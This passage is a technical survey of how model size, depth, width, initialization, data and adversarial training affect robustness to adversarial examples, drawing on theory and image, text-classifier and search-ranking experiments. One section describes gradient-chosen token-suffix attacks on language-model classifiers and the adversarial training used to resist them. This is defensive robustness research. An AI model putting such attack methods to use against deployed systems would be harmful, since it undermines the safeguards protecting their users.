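Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step, so whether extra parameters make a large network more robust depends on the initial weights and on how training changes them. Theorists have studied both, mostly in networks much simpler than those used in practice.

### Networks before training

A network with random weights classifies at random, but we can still measure how far an input has to move to change the answer. If a linear function of d inputs has weights that point in a random direction, a given input x is almost perpendicular to that direction. Its score is therefore typically about 1/√d of the largest score an input of that length could have, and a step of about ‖x‖/√d directly against the weights is enough to flip the sign. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that step is about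 1.8% of the image's length.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that random ReLU networks of any fixed depth behave in the same way. For any given input, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random weights, a step along the gradient flips the sign of the output, and the length of this step relative to the input is at most

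c · √(log(1/δ)/d),

where c depends only on the number of layers. The gradient hardly changes within a ball larger than this step, so the network is almost linear there. For untrained networks, at least, this supports the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that linearity causes adversarial examples.

Width does not appear in the formula, but the proof restricts it. The narrowest layer (counting the input) must be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, and in the proof that exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers. No network that anyone could build would meet this condition, so the theorem describes a limit rather than any particular network.

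Bartlett and colleagues show that when the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random network can compute a nearly constant function. This removes the adversarial examples, but the network is useless as a classifier because it gives almost the same output for every input. The researchers do not know how sensitivity changes between these extremes.

Earlier proofs also had an upper limit on width. For two-layer ReLU networks it was exp(d^0.24), which is only about 960 units for CIFAR-10 inputs if one takes the formula literally, so extremely wide random networks might still have been safer. Montanari and Wu (2022) ruled this out in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. They proved that however fast the width grows with d, a relatively tiny step along the gradient flips the sign of the output with a probability that approaches 1. Their proof needs the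 network to be nearly linear only along the direction of the attack, not throughout the input's neighbourhood, and it covers many activation functions besides ReLU.

These theorems concern one given input at a time. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant, which is the network's steepest slope over all inputs. For random ReLU networks with d inputs, H hidden layers and no bias terms, this constant is of order √(d · ln(eH)) when measured in straight-line distance. Going from 1 hidden layer to 100 multiplies this by only 2.4, and width has no effect once it exceeds roughly d · H⁶. For MNIST images and ten hidden layers, that would be hundreds of millions of units per layer. With bias terms, the paper's upper bound grows faster, as √H + √ln(width), so size could have a stronger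 effect in those networks.

### Average sensitivity after lazy training

In very wide networks, training can fit the data while barely moving any weight from its initial value, because many tiny changes add up. Theorists call this lazy training, and it lets them apply results about random networks to trained ones.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, use it to ask how width, depth and the size of the initial weights affect robustness on average. They move an image x to a random point x̂ at most ε away, and estimate from the gradient how much the output changes:

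P(f, ε) = E ‖∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x̂)‖.

The average E is taken over images, random points and initial weights. Zhu and colleagues call P "perturbation stability", but a larger P means a less stable network, and the same name earlier referred to a different quantity, the share of stable inputs. "Average sensitivity" is therefore a better term here.

Their networks have D layers of weights, m units in each hidden layer, d inputs and K outputs. The initial weights are random with mean zero and standard deviation β₁ in the first layer, β in the middle layers and β_D in the last. Leaving out constant factors, Zhu and colleagues prove that

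P(f, ε)/ε ≲ ( √(D³m²β₁²β_D²) · e^(−m/D³) + √(mKβ₁²β_D²) ) · γ^(D−2),

where γ = β/√(2/m) compares the middle weights with the size that keeps a signal equally strong from layer to layer. Three common ways of choosing the initial weights give the following bounds:

| Initialization | β₁ | β | β_D | Bound on P/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | √(1/d) | √(1/m) | √(1/m) | (√(D³m/d) · e^(−m/D³) + √(K/d)) · (1/√2)^(D−2) |
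| He | √(2/d) | √(2/m) | √(2/m) | √(D³m/d) · e^(−m/D³) + √(K/d) |
| NTK | √(2/m) | √(2/m) | √(1/K) | √(D³m/K) · e^(−m/D³) + 1 |

NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, the mathematical tool that describes lazy training.

All three bounds depend on width m through √m · e^(−m/D³). When m is small, the exponential is close to 1 and the square root makes the bound grow. When m is large compared with D³, the exponential brings the product close to zero, and the rest of the bound does not depend on width. Earlier bounds, including one that follows from *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, keep growing with √m.

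Zhu and colleagues call the rise the underparameterized regime and the fall the overparameterized one, but this description is loose because the formula does not contain the number of training examples. The product peaks at m = D³/2, which is 500 for ten layers. A ten-layer MNIST network of that width has about 2.4 million parameters for 60,000 images, so it is already heavily overparameterized. The omitted constants could move the peak, but the relevant quantity in the bound is width relative to the cube of the depth.

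Depth affects sensitivity because ReLU units set about half of their inputs to zero, which halves the average squared signal at every layer. He initialization doubles the variance of the weights to compensate, so γ = 1 and the bound can grow with depth only through D³. NTK initialization does the same in the middle layers. LeCun initialization doesn't compensate, so γ = 1/√2 and each extra layer multiplies the bound by 0.71.

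Putting in numbers shows that the pattern is less simple than "depth helps" or "depth hurts". For MNIST images, ten classes and a width of 1,000, again without constants, the formulas give:

| Layers D | He | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 13 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 89 | 0.17 |

Under He initialization, depth does not affect the bound until D³ approaches the width. Under LeCun initialization, the bound falls, rises and then falls again. These are only upper bounds, so a rise in one does not prove that sensitivity rises.

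Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST for 50 epochs, with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384. Under He initialization, average sensitivity rose and then fell as width increased, at every depth. Deeper networks were more sensitive under He initialization but less sensitive under LeCun initialization.

In two-layer networks trained from very small initial weights, with a standard deviation of 1/m², the weights moved a long way relative to their initial size, so training was no longer lazy. Average sensitivity was much lower and fell steadily as width increased. A theorem in the paper predicts this fall, but only for early training, when low sensitivity is expected because the outputs are still close to zero.

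In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) object that this measure averages over random changes, whereas an attacker picks the worst one. As in the linear example of the first section, a random step changes the output by only about 1/√d as much as the best step of the same length. The measure therefore greatly overstates absolute robustness, but this matters less when comparing widths and depths, because the ratio is the same for all one-output networks with the same number of inputs.

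A more serious problem is that the measure, like the Lipschitz constant, depends on the scale of the scores. Without bias terms, He and LeCun initialization differ only in that scale, so before training they give equally large margins at any depth. Some of the apparent benefit of depth under LeCun initialization may just come from smaller scores. The shrinking signal also makes deep networks hard to train, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

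### Training that passes over robust solutions

Outside the lazy regime it is usually too hard to follow every weight through training, but for some networks one can work out where training ends up. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, did this for two-layer ReLU networks. They consider gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and rely on a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. Once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training with a standard loss turns the weights towards a solution of

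minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where θ is the list of all parameters and the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1. (Strictly, training is only sure to reach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum.) Training therefore favours small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1. For a linear classifier, this is the same as maximizing the distance from the examples to the boundary. For a network with a hidden layer it isn't, as an example by Vardi and colleagues shows.

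Suppose there are d training inputs, each with the value √d in one coordinate and zero everywhere else. Half have the label +1 and half −1. A network can classify them by giving each input its own hidden unit with a bias of −1. Each unit then outputs 1 for its own input and is well below its activation threshold for all others. An attacker has to move an input by at least √d/2 to flip its label, which is 14 in 784 dimensions.

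Halving the incoming weights and setting the biases to zero leaves every input's score unchanged, but reduces the sum of the squares of the hidden units' weights and biases from 788 to 1. By the criterion that training follows, this is a far better solution. But each unit is now exactly at its threshold for all the inputs that belong to other units, so the slightest change to one of those inputs can switch it on. An attacker who starts from a positive example can move it slightly towards all 392 negative examples at once. Each of their units contributes only 4/784, but together they lower the score from 1 to −1. This step has a length of 2.8, and would have the same length in a million dimensions.

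Vardi and colleagues prove that this happens generally when the training inputs have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. With n such inputs and a fair share of each label, a change of order √(d/n) flips the network's prediction for every input. The same change, apart from its sign, works for all the examples and for every network that training might converge to, whatever the width or initial weights. Networks with at least one hidden unit per example can be robust, but training does not find the robust ones.

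The proof only works for few examples, at most about d/3 if they are exactly perpendicular and about √d if they are random. In experiments, the networks were still fragile with up to d^1.5 random examples. Vardi and colleagues also varied the width from 100 to 8,000 units, using as many examples as dimensions, and the smallest successful change stayed almost the same size. They trained the networks until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, much further than anyone would in practice, and tested the attack only on training examples.

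*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new data. The inputs have d dimensions and fall into k clusters whose centers are nearly perpendicular, and each cluster has a single label. The training set can be large. Two-layer networks of any width then classify new inputs correctly, even with far more parameters than examples, so overfitting doesn't explain their vulnerability. A change of order √(d/k) flips nearly all of these classifications, while a network with one unit per cluster would withstand changes of up to √d/8. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, ignoring constants, an attacker needs a change of about 10, while the clusters are about 100 apart.

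The trained network responds to the directions of all k clusters at once, much as a linear classifier would. Near each input, the robust network responds only to the direction of that input's own cluster. When the clusters are tight, even a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is far more robust than the trained network. The universal law of robustness can't explain this failure, because a network with only k units could already be robust. With few clusters, √(d/k) is not much smaller than √d, so the theorem shows a large gap between the two only when there are many clusters.

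*Feature Averaging (2024)* reports the same gap for gradient descent with ordinary steps: the trained network withstands changes about √k times smaller than the best available network does. In this setting, changing the activation function can close the gap, but extra width can't. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), ReLU units tend to learn the average direction of a whole class, whereas units with a polynomial version of ReLU learn the individual clusters. The size of the changes that the resulting networks withstand does not shrink as the number of clusters grows. Shallow networks with the new units were also much more robust on real data sets.

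Even when training converges to the most robust solution, it may take too long to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed perhaps the smallest possible case, a network with two ReLU units and two training points, at −1 and 1. The best boundary is at 0, and gradient descent converges to it. But from almost every starting point, the boundary's distance from 0 after t steps shrinks only as 1/ln(t), so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. The distance also depends on how unbalanced the two units were at the start, so the effect of the initial weights can outlast any practical training run. Smorodinsky and colleagues consider it highly improbable that larger networks converge faster, but they prove nothing about them.

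### When adding parameters is enough

Extra parameters can still help. Bombari and colleagues found that increasing size can make the NTK model robust, but not the random features model. The NTK model replaces a network with its linear approximation around the initial weights, and so imitates lazy training. For both models, one can calculate the outcome of training exactly.

For a new input z, Bombari and colleagues define the sensitivity as

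S(z) = ‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖.

If S is 5, moving z by 1% of its length can change the output by about 0.05. A model is robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as the amount of data and the number of dimensions grow.

For random features models trained on n examples with noisy labels, S is at least of order n^(1/6). The proof shows that adding units doesn't lower this bound, because the interaction between a new input and the training data grows in proportion to the number of units, while the factor that converts it into a slope shrinks in the same proportion. The bound grows slowly with n, since doubling it takes 64 times as much data. The theorem holds only when n is well below d^1.5, which is about 22,000 for MNIST, so it doesn't cover the full set of 60,000 images.

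For NTK models with p parameters, Bombari and colleagues prove an upper bound instead. When there are at least about as many hidden units as examples, S is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithm. This matches the universal law's lower bound, so about nd parameters are necessary and, apart from the logarithm, sufficient for robustness. However, the proof allows at most about d hidden units, and robustness requires more hidden units than examples. The guarantee therefore applies only when there are fewer examples than input dimensions. It does not cover MNIST, which has 77 times as many images as pixels.

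The two theorems also assume different activation functions. The theorem for NTK models requires an even function, meaning one that gives x and −x the same output, such as x². The theorem for random features excludes even functions because it requires the activation's average slope to be nonzero. In experiments on artificial data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the activation function affected sensitivity in both models. On the artificial data, as parameters were added, sensitivity levelled off with tanh, an S-shaped function, but kept falling with x². In the NTK model, the level reached with tanh was about ten times higher. Differences in activation function may therefore largely explain why adding parameters can make one model robust but not the other.

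A more recent result makes the length of training decisive. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study idealized, extremely wide ReLU networks that estimate a function from n noisy examples. Suppose an attacker can move inputs by a distance r, and the true function has smoothness s (roughly, the number of times one can differentiate it). The smallest squared error that any method can guarantee under attack is then of order

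r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The part with r is the unavoidable error from the attack, and the part with n is the error from limited data. The wide networks achieve this optimum if training stops early. If training continues until they fit every noisy label, their error under attack grows without limit as the number of examples increases.

This is consistent with the guarantee for NTK models by Bombari and colleagues, because Hou and colleagues keep the number of dimensions fixed while adding examples. Fitting the noise then takes steeper and steeper slopes, as in the n^(1/d) bound of the previous section. Hou and colleagues also show that an estimator can fit every noisy label and converge to the true function on unmodified inputs, yet have infinite error under attack. It fits the noise with narrow spikes, which a random input rarely hits but an attacker can aim for.

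*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) likewise ties robustness to the initial weights and the number of epochs, and concludes that longer training improves clean accuracy but reduces robustness. Von Berg and colleagues, however, saw margins on MNIST keep growing after their networks had fitted the data. Label noise may explain some of this disagreement. Once a network has fitted clean labels, further training can still push the boundary away from the examples, but with noisy labels it may first have to bend the boundary around the mislabelled ones.

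## Size in networks trained to resist attacks

Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training rewards a network for being robust. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as an optimization problem with an attacker inside it:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ denotes the parameters, and the average is over training images x with labels y. The inner maximum is the loss under the attacker's best change δ. No practical method finds this δ exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with a multi-step attack, which takes many small steps to increase the loss while keeping δ within the budget.

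### Why small networks fail to train

Mądry and colleagues argued that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary, and therefore a larger network. Suppose a classifier has to separate two positive points, at (0, 0.5) and (4, 4.5), from a negative one at (2, 1.5). The line y = x separates them. But if an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.3, the classifier has to give the same answer throughout a square around each point. No straight line separates the negative square from both positive ones, but a bent boundary does so easily because the squares are far apart.

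They tested the argument on MNIST with a small convolutional network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and then 64 hidden units. They repeatedly doubled its size and trained each version against adversarial changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The smallest networks could learn to classify digits under ordinary training, but under adversarial training they gave the same answer for every image, which guarantees about 10% accuracy under any attack. A network too small to be both accurate and robust does better under attack this way than by being accurate and fragile. This behavior also explains the 10% robust accuracy at the low end of the MNIST figures that Bubeck and Sellke compared with their law.

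The first layer of the larger MNIST network learned to apply a threshold to the pixels, much like the rounding in Nakkiran's first task. These thresholds also interfere with gradient-based attacks. When the attack budget limited straight-line distance instead of the change per pixel, the multi-step attack failed even at quite large distances, but an attack that doesn't use gradients showed that the network was considerably more fragile than it had seemed.

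On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide, which has roughly a hundred times as many weights. Attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Under one-step attack | Under multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Narrow | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
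| Against one-step attack | Narrow | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Against one-step attack | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against multi-step attack | Narrow | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Against multi-step attack | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The attack used in training matters more here than size. Both networks that trained against the one-step attack scored higher on images altered by that attack than on clean ones, which suggests that they had learned to recognize traces of the attack. Extra width improved this recognition but gave no protection against the stronger attack.

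With multi-step training, the wide network gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of robust accuracy. The attack success rate, calculated from the identity in the first section, rose from 45.0% to 47.5%. The wide network therefore classifies more images correctly under attack, but its correct answers are slightly easier to overturn. The loss on adversarial examples made from the training images fell from 1.11 to 0.02. The wide network had nearly memorized these examples, and little of this improvement carried over to new images.

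Mądry and colleagues concluded that robustness requires a much larger network than ordinary accuracy does. Their MNIST results support this well, but their CIFAR-10 experiments compared only two network sizes and showed a small benefit from the larger one. Mądry and colleagues also found that larger networks were harder to fool with adversarial examples made using a different network, because the two networks' gradients were less similar.

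### Correct answers and stable answers

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* challenged the view, which researchers had treated as settled for several years, that adversarial training needs wide networks. It split robustness into accuracy, meaning that the network classifies an image correctly, and perturbation stability, meaning that no allowed change to the image alters the prediction. An image is robust if both hold. Greater width could therefore improve accuracy but reduce stability, and raise or lower robust accuracy depending on which effect is larger.

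The researchers mostly used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimizes

loss on the clean image + λ · (largest change in the prediction within the budget).

The number λ sets the weight given to stability in training. The networks are versions of WideResNet-34, a residual network with 34 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with 1, 5 and 10 times the basic number of channels. The widest version has about 46 million parameters and the narrowest about a hundredth of that. The figures below are averages of three runs at a budget of 8/255, except the last column, which is calculated from clean and robust accuracy.

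| λ | Width | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 37.3% |
| 6 | 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 35.5% |
| 6 | 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 36.2% |
| 18 | 1 | 70.1% | 74.6% | 47.0% | 33.0% |
| 18 | 5 | 80.0% | 73.8% | 55.4% | 30.7% |
| 18 | 10 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 31.4% |

At λ = 6, the value earlier work recommended, stability falls as width grows. Increasing the width from 5 to 10 roughly quadruples the number of parameters but does not improve robust accuracy.

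Their explanation is that wider networks have larger local Lipschitz constants. Their proof assumes lazy training and gives the bound from the previous section that keeps growing with the square root of the width. An upper bound can grow without the constants themselves growing, so the measurements are better evidence. During training, the steepest slopes that the attack encountered were generally steeper in wider networks.

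In the same paper, a larger penalty λ corrected this problem. The best value was 9 for the narrowest network, 12 for width 5 and 18 for width 10, with robust accuracies of 48.0%, 55.6% and 56.4%. With these values, robustness rose with width. Standard adversarial training gave a similar result. With the usual penalty of 1, the network of width 10 was slightly less robust than the one of width 5 (50.1% compared with 50.9%), but with a penalty of 2 it was more robust (55.8% compared with 54.1%). The widest network might improve further with a larger penalty, since 2 was the largest value tried.

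This matters for any comparison of sizes, because researchers had often tuned λ on a small network and reused it on a large one to save time. Trying six values on the widest network took 192 GPU hours. The paper proposes a faster method that adjusts λ during training to keep the ratio between the two parts of the loss at the value that worked best for a small network. This method took 50 hours, produced a λ of 16.4 and reached 56.5%.

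The fall in stability is also less worrying than it looks, because stability counts wrong answers too. At λ = 6, the narrowest network gave stable correct answers for 47.8% of the images and stable wrong answers for 21.5%, compared with 54.2% and 13.1% for the widest. The widest network had more stable correct answers, and its total was lower only because it had far fewer stable wrong ones. Around nine in ten wrong answers count as stable, probably because the attack is designed to lower the predicted probability of the correct class, which need not change an answer that is already wrong.

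The attack success rate does not count those mistakes. Under TRADES, it was slightly lower for the widest network than for the narrowest, but under standard adversarial training with a penalty of 1, it rose from 37.9% to 41.5%, in line with the results of Mądry and colleagues. So whether a wider network is easier to attack depends on both the variant of adversarial training and the measure.

### Where in a network the parameters help

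All of these experiments widened the whole network at once. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed one part at a time in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*. WideResNet-34 has three stages, each with five blocks of two convolutional layers. Each stage has a lower resolution and more channels than the one before, so the last stage holds most of the parameters.

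Huang and colleagues varied the number of blocks in each of a network's three stages, using 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and trained all 125 combinations with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million. Among those with about 20 million, robust accuracy varied by around 6 points. The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and about half as many parameters as the standard design, which ranked 45th. The five best networks all had one or three blocks in the last stage. Because Huang and colleagues ranked the networks on the test images, the best network's score is probably a little too high, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

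Changing one stage at a time gave similar results. Removing blocks from either of the early stages reduced robustness, while removing them from the last stage increased it. Width had a similar effect. Cutting the width of the last stage from 10 to 4 reduced the network to 17 million parameters and raised robust accuracy by 2 or 3 points, but removing the last stage entirely lowered it by 2 points.

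Next, Huang and colleagues kept these improved proportions and scaled the width of the whole network up and down. The last column is again calculated from the other figures.

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 80.6% | 50.9% | 36.9% |
| 4.3 million | 84.3% | 54.1% | 35.9% |
| 17 million | 87.0% | 55.0% | 36.8% |
| 38 million | 87.7% | 55.3% | 36.9% |
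| 68 million | 88.1% | 55.4% | 37.2% |

Making the networks 64 times larger raised robust accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, and most of that gain came from the first fourfold increase. The larger networks did better under attack because they classified more images correctly to begin with. The attack success rate, which is the share of those correct answers that the attack overturns, hardly changed with size.

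Huang and colleagues explain the advantage of a small last stage as a trade-off. A network needs capacity to fit the adversarial examples, but their upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a randomly weighted network grows with width, and exponentially with depth. The bound doesn't distinguish between stages, so it can't explain why the last one matters more. When they measured slopes in the trained networks, narrowing the last stage reduced the slope of the whole network, whereas narrowing the first stage reduced only that stage's slope. They suggest that the last stage matters more because it is closest to the output.

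The gains shrink under stronger attacks. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. At nearly equal size (66 and 68 million parameters), the improved proportions raised accuracy by 2.3 points under a 20-step attack but only 0.9 points under AutoAttack. With TRADES training, the gain under AutoAttack was 1.6 points. The type of network can matter as much as its proportions. DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, has 7 million parameters and kept 50.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.2% for the conventional WideResNet with 66 million.

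*RobArch* (2023) reports a similar result for networks based on ResNet-50, which were more robust when depth increased over the first three stages and dropped sharply in the fourth. However, combining the individually best settings didn't produce the best network, so the benefits of such rules may not add together. The rules also don't apply directly to pruning, which removes weights after training. Huang and colleagues removed whole blocks and channels before training, so the remaining ones could adapt.

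### Size and data together

In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, adding training images and using a training method designed for them had a much larger effect than any rearrangement of layers. The 66-million-parameter network's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from between 49.2% and 51.8%, with three methods that used only the original 50,000 images, to 61.0% with 500,000 additional images and the method designed for them.

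Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, therefore varied size and data together. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, which generative models had produced. They then fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to estimate. The loss combines performance on clean and attacked images. Adding parameters shrinks only the first term, so at some point a larger network stops helping unless it also has more data. The last term remains even with unlimited parameters and images.

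For high-quality images, the two exponents were nearly equal, so the best use of ten times as much computation is a network about 3.0 times as large and a data set about 3.3 times as large. With poor images, the best choice shifts towards larger networks, because additional images help less. Image quality also changes B and E in the fitted formula, so the value of size depends on the data in more than one way.

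By this formula, the network that then held the record on CIFAR-10 was too large. It had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.7% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.6%. For a fixed amount of computation, a bigger network can be less robust because it is trained on fewer images. The optimum is fairly flat, since halving the network's size requires only about 10% more computation for the same loss.

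Their best network, WideResNet-94-16, was trained on 500 million samples. Its accuracy was 93.7% on clean images and 73.7% under attack, which gives an attack success rate of about 21%. The largest network of Huang and colleagues, with standard training on the original images, had a rate of about 43% under AutoAttack. The combination of size, data and better training makes correct answers much harder to overturn, which size alone did not do in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

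In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked WideResNet-94-16 first for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The network has about 365 million parameters, an estimate based on the 70- and 82-layer versions, which have 267 and 316 million. A modified version scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but the apparent improvement came from a weakness in that test, and another attack reduced the score to 73.1%.

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however large the network and the data set. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network needed. To find out where the limit comes from, three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network had misclassified. On average, they gave the original label for about 64% of them. Assuming people would classify all the other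 attacked images correctly, human accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of these images invalid because they had become ambiguous or now clearly showed something other than their labeled class. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%. The definition of an adversarial example matters here because the benchmark compares each answer with the correct class of the original image. This problem rarely arises in attacks on fragile networks, which succeed with changes that don't affect how a person would classify the image.

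The agreement between the two figures near 90% is only suggestive, because the formula extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude of computation and the three people were not independent of the study. The limit also applies only to this data set and attack budget. A smaller budget would spoil fewer images, so the limit should be higher.

### Text classifiers and search engines

Language models cover a much wider range of sizes than image classifiers. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned the models into classifiers by replacing the output layer, which normally predicts the next piece of text, with one that chooses between two classes. The tasks included recognizing spam and telling whether a film review is positive.

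Text has no pixel values to change, so the attacker's budget is a number of added tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The main attack uses the model's gradients to choose ten tokens and adds them to the end of the text. Howe and colleagues measured the attack success rate, which excludes a small model's ordinary mistakes from the comparison.

Without adversarial training, size had no consistent effect. On film reviews, the attack almost always succeeded against the smallest Pythia model but succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to judge whether the first word of a text is longer than the second, size made no visible difference. Attack success varied less with size among the Qwen2.5 models, perhaps partly because they cover a narrower range of sizes.

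After adversarial training, the results were much more regular. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 attempts, successful or not, to a growing pool, and trained on a mixture of clean and attacked texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation overall, because each round required more. Those that were more robust at the start remained more robust, but training did not increase their advantage.

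Search engines show the same contrast. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, studied models that turn queries and documents into lists of numbers and rank documents by how well the lists match. The attacker replaces important words in a document with synonyms to move it up the ranking. With standard training, robustness tended to improve with size, but it fluctuated too much for any formula to fit. After adversarial training it followed

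loss = (M/N)^μ + δ,

where N is again the number of parameters. The fitted constants are M = 694,000, μ = 1.14 and δ = 0.22. The formula gives a loss of 0.88 for a model with 1 million parameters, 0.27 for 10 million and 0.22 for 82 million, the largest size tested, so nearly all the benefit of size comes early.

This curve fits robustness less closely (R² = 0.91) than a curve of the same form fits ordinary ranking quality (R² = 0.999). Liu and colleagues also fitted a curve for the amount of training data, with a much closer fit (R² = 0.995). But for the largest model with nearly all the data, that curve gives a loss of about 0.09 instead of 0.22, so the exact constants are not very reliable. The change from erratic to smooth is a more reliable result. Liu and colleagues suggest that models behave inconsistently on adversarial examples because they haven't been trained on anything similar,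 and become consistent once they have. On this view, the robustness of an ordinarily trained model is mostly due to chance in its training, which would also explain the mixed results of Howe and colleagues.

Attackers may use an attack that the model did not train on, and larger size helped against such attacks only in some cases. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on spam with the attack's tokens added at the end of the text, then tested them with the tokens inserted 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, models of all sizes remained vulnerable. Training against purely random tokens helped small models more than large ones, reducing the stronger attack's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%.

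Larger models also take more computation to attack, partly because an attack runs the model many times and each run of a larger model requires more of it. To correct for this, Howe and colleagues divided the computation used in an attack by the computation used in the model's original training. All Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so this ratio largely removes the effect of size on the computation per run and mainly reflects the number of attack steps. By this measure, too, larger models were usually harder to attack, and a small amount of adversarial training made the pattern clearer.

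Larger models also require more computation from the defender. On the spam task, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. At every model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much to maintain that rate. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and if that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it. This projection assumes the attack method stays the same, so a more efficient attack could cancel the gain from size.

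## Comparisons of ordinarily trained models, simple and complex

Any effect of complexity on the robustness of ordinarily trained networks is incidental, and researchers disagree even about its direction. Some found simpler models harder to attack, some found deeper ones harder to attack, and others found almost no relation with size. Much of the disagreement comes from what else changed along with complexity. The experiments ranged from changing a single training setting to comparing networks that different teams had designed years apart.

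### One architecture, two levels of regularization

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, came closest to changing complexity alone. For each of five learning algorithms, they trained one strongly regularized and one weakly regularized model, at settings that gave similar accuracy on clean inputs. One algorithm was a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units, trained with a weight decay of either 0.01 or zero. Both versions had the same number of parameters. The other four were older kinds of classifier, three of them linear.

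Demontis and colleagues compared weakly and strongly regularized versions of models that tell handwritten eights from nines. The attacker had full access to the model and could move an image by a straight-line distance of 1, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For every algorithm, the weakly regularized version made more errors under attack. They repeated the comparison on ten random splits of the data, and their p-values, all below 0.01, imply that the weakly regularized version did worse in all ten. They found the same with detectors of malicious Android apps, where the attacker could add a few features, such as permission requests, to an app.

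They explain the result by the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If an attacker can move the input by a small distance ε, the loss rises by at most about

ε · ‖∇ₓ loss‖,

so doubling the gradient doubles the damage that the same change can do. The weakly regularized versions had larger gradients under every algorithm. But gradient size is a poor guide when the algorithms differ. The weakly regularized logistic classifier, which is linear, had the largest gradients of all the models and still wasn't the most vulnerable. A likely reason is that gradients, like the Lipschitz constant, depend on the scale of a model's scores.

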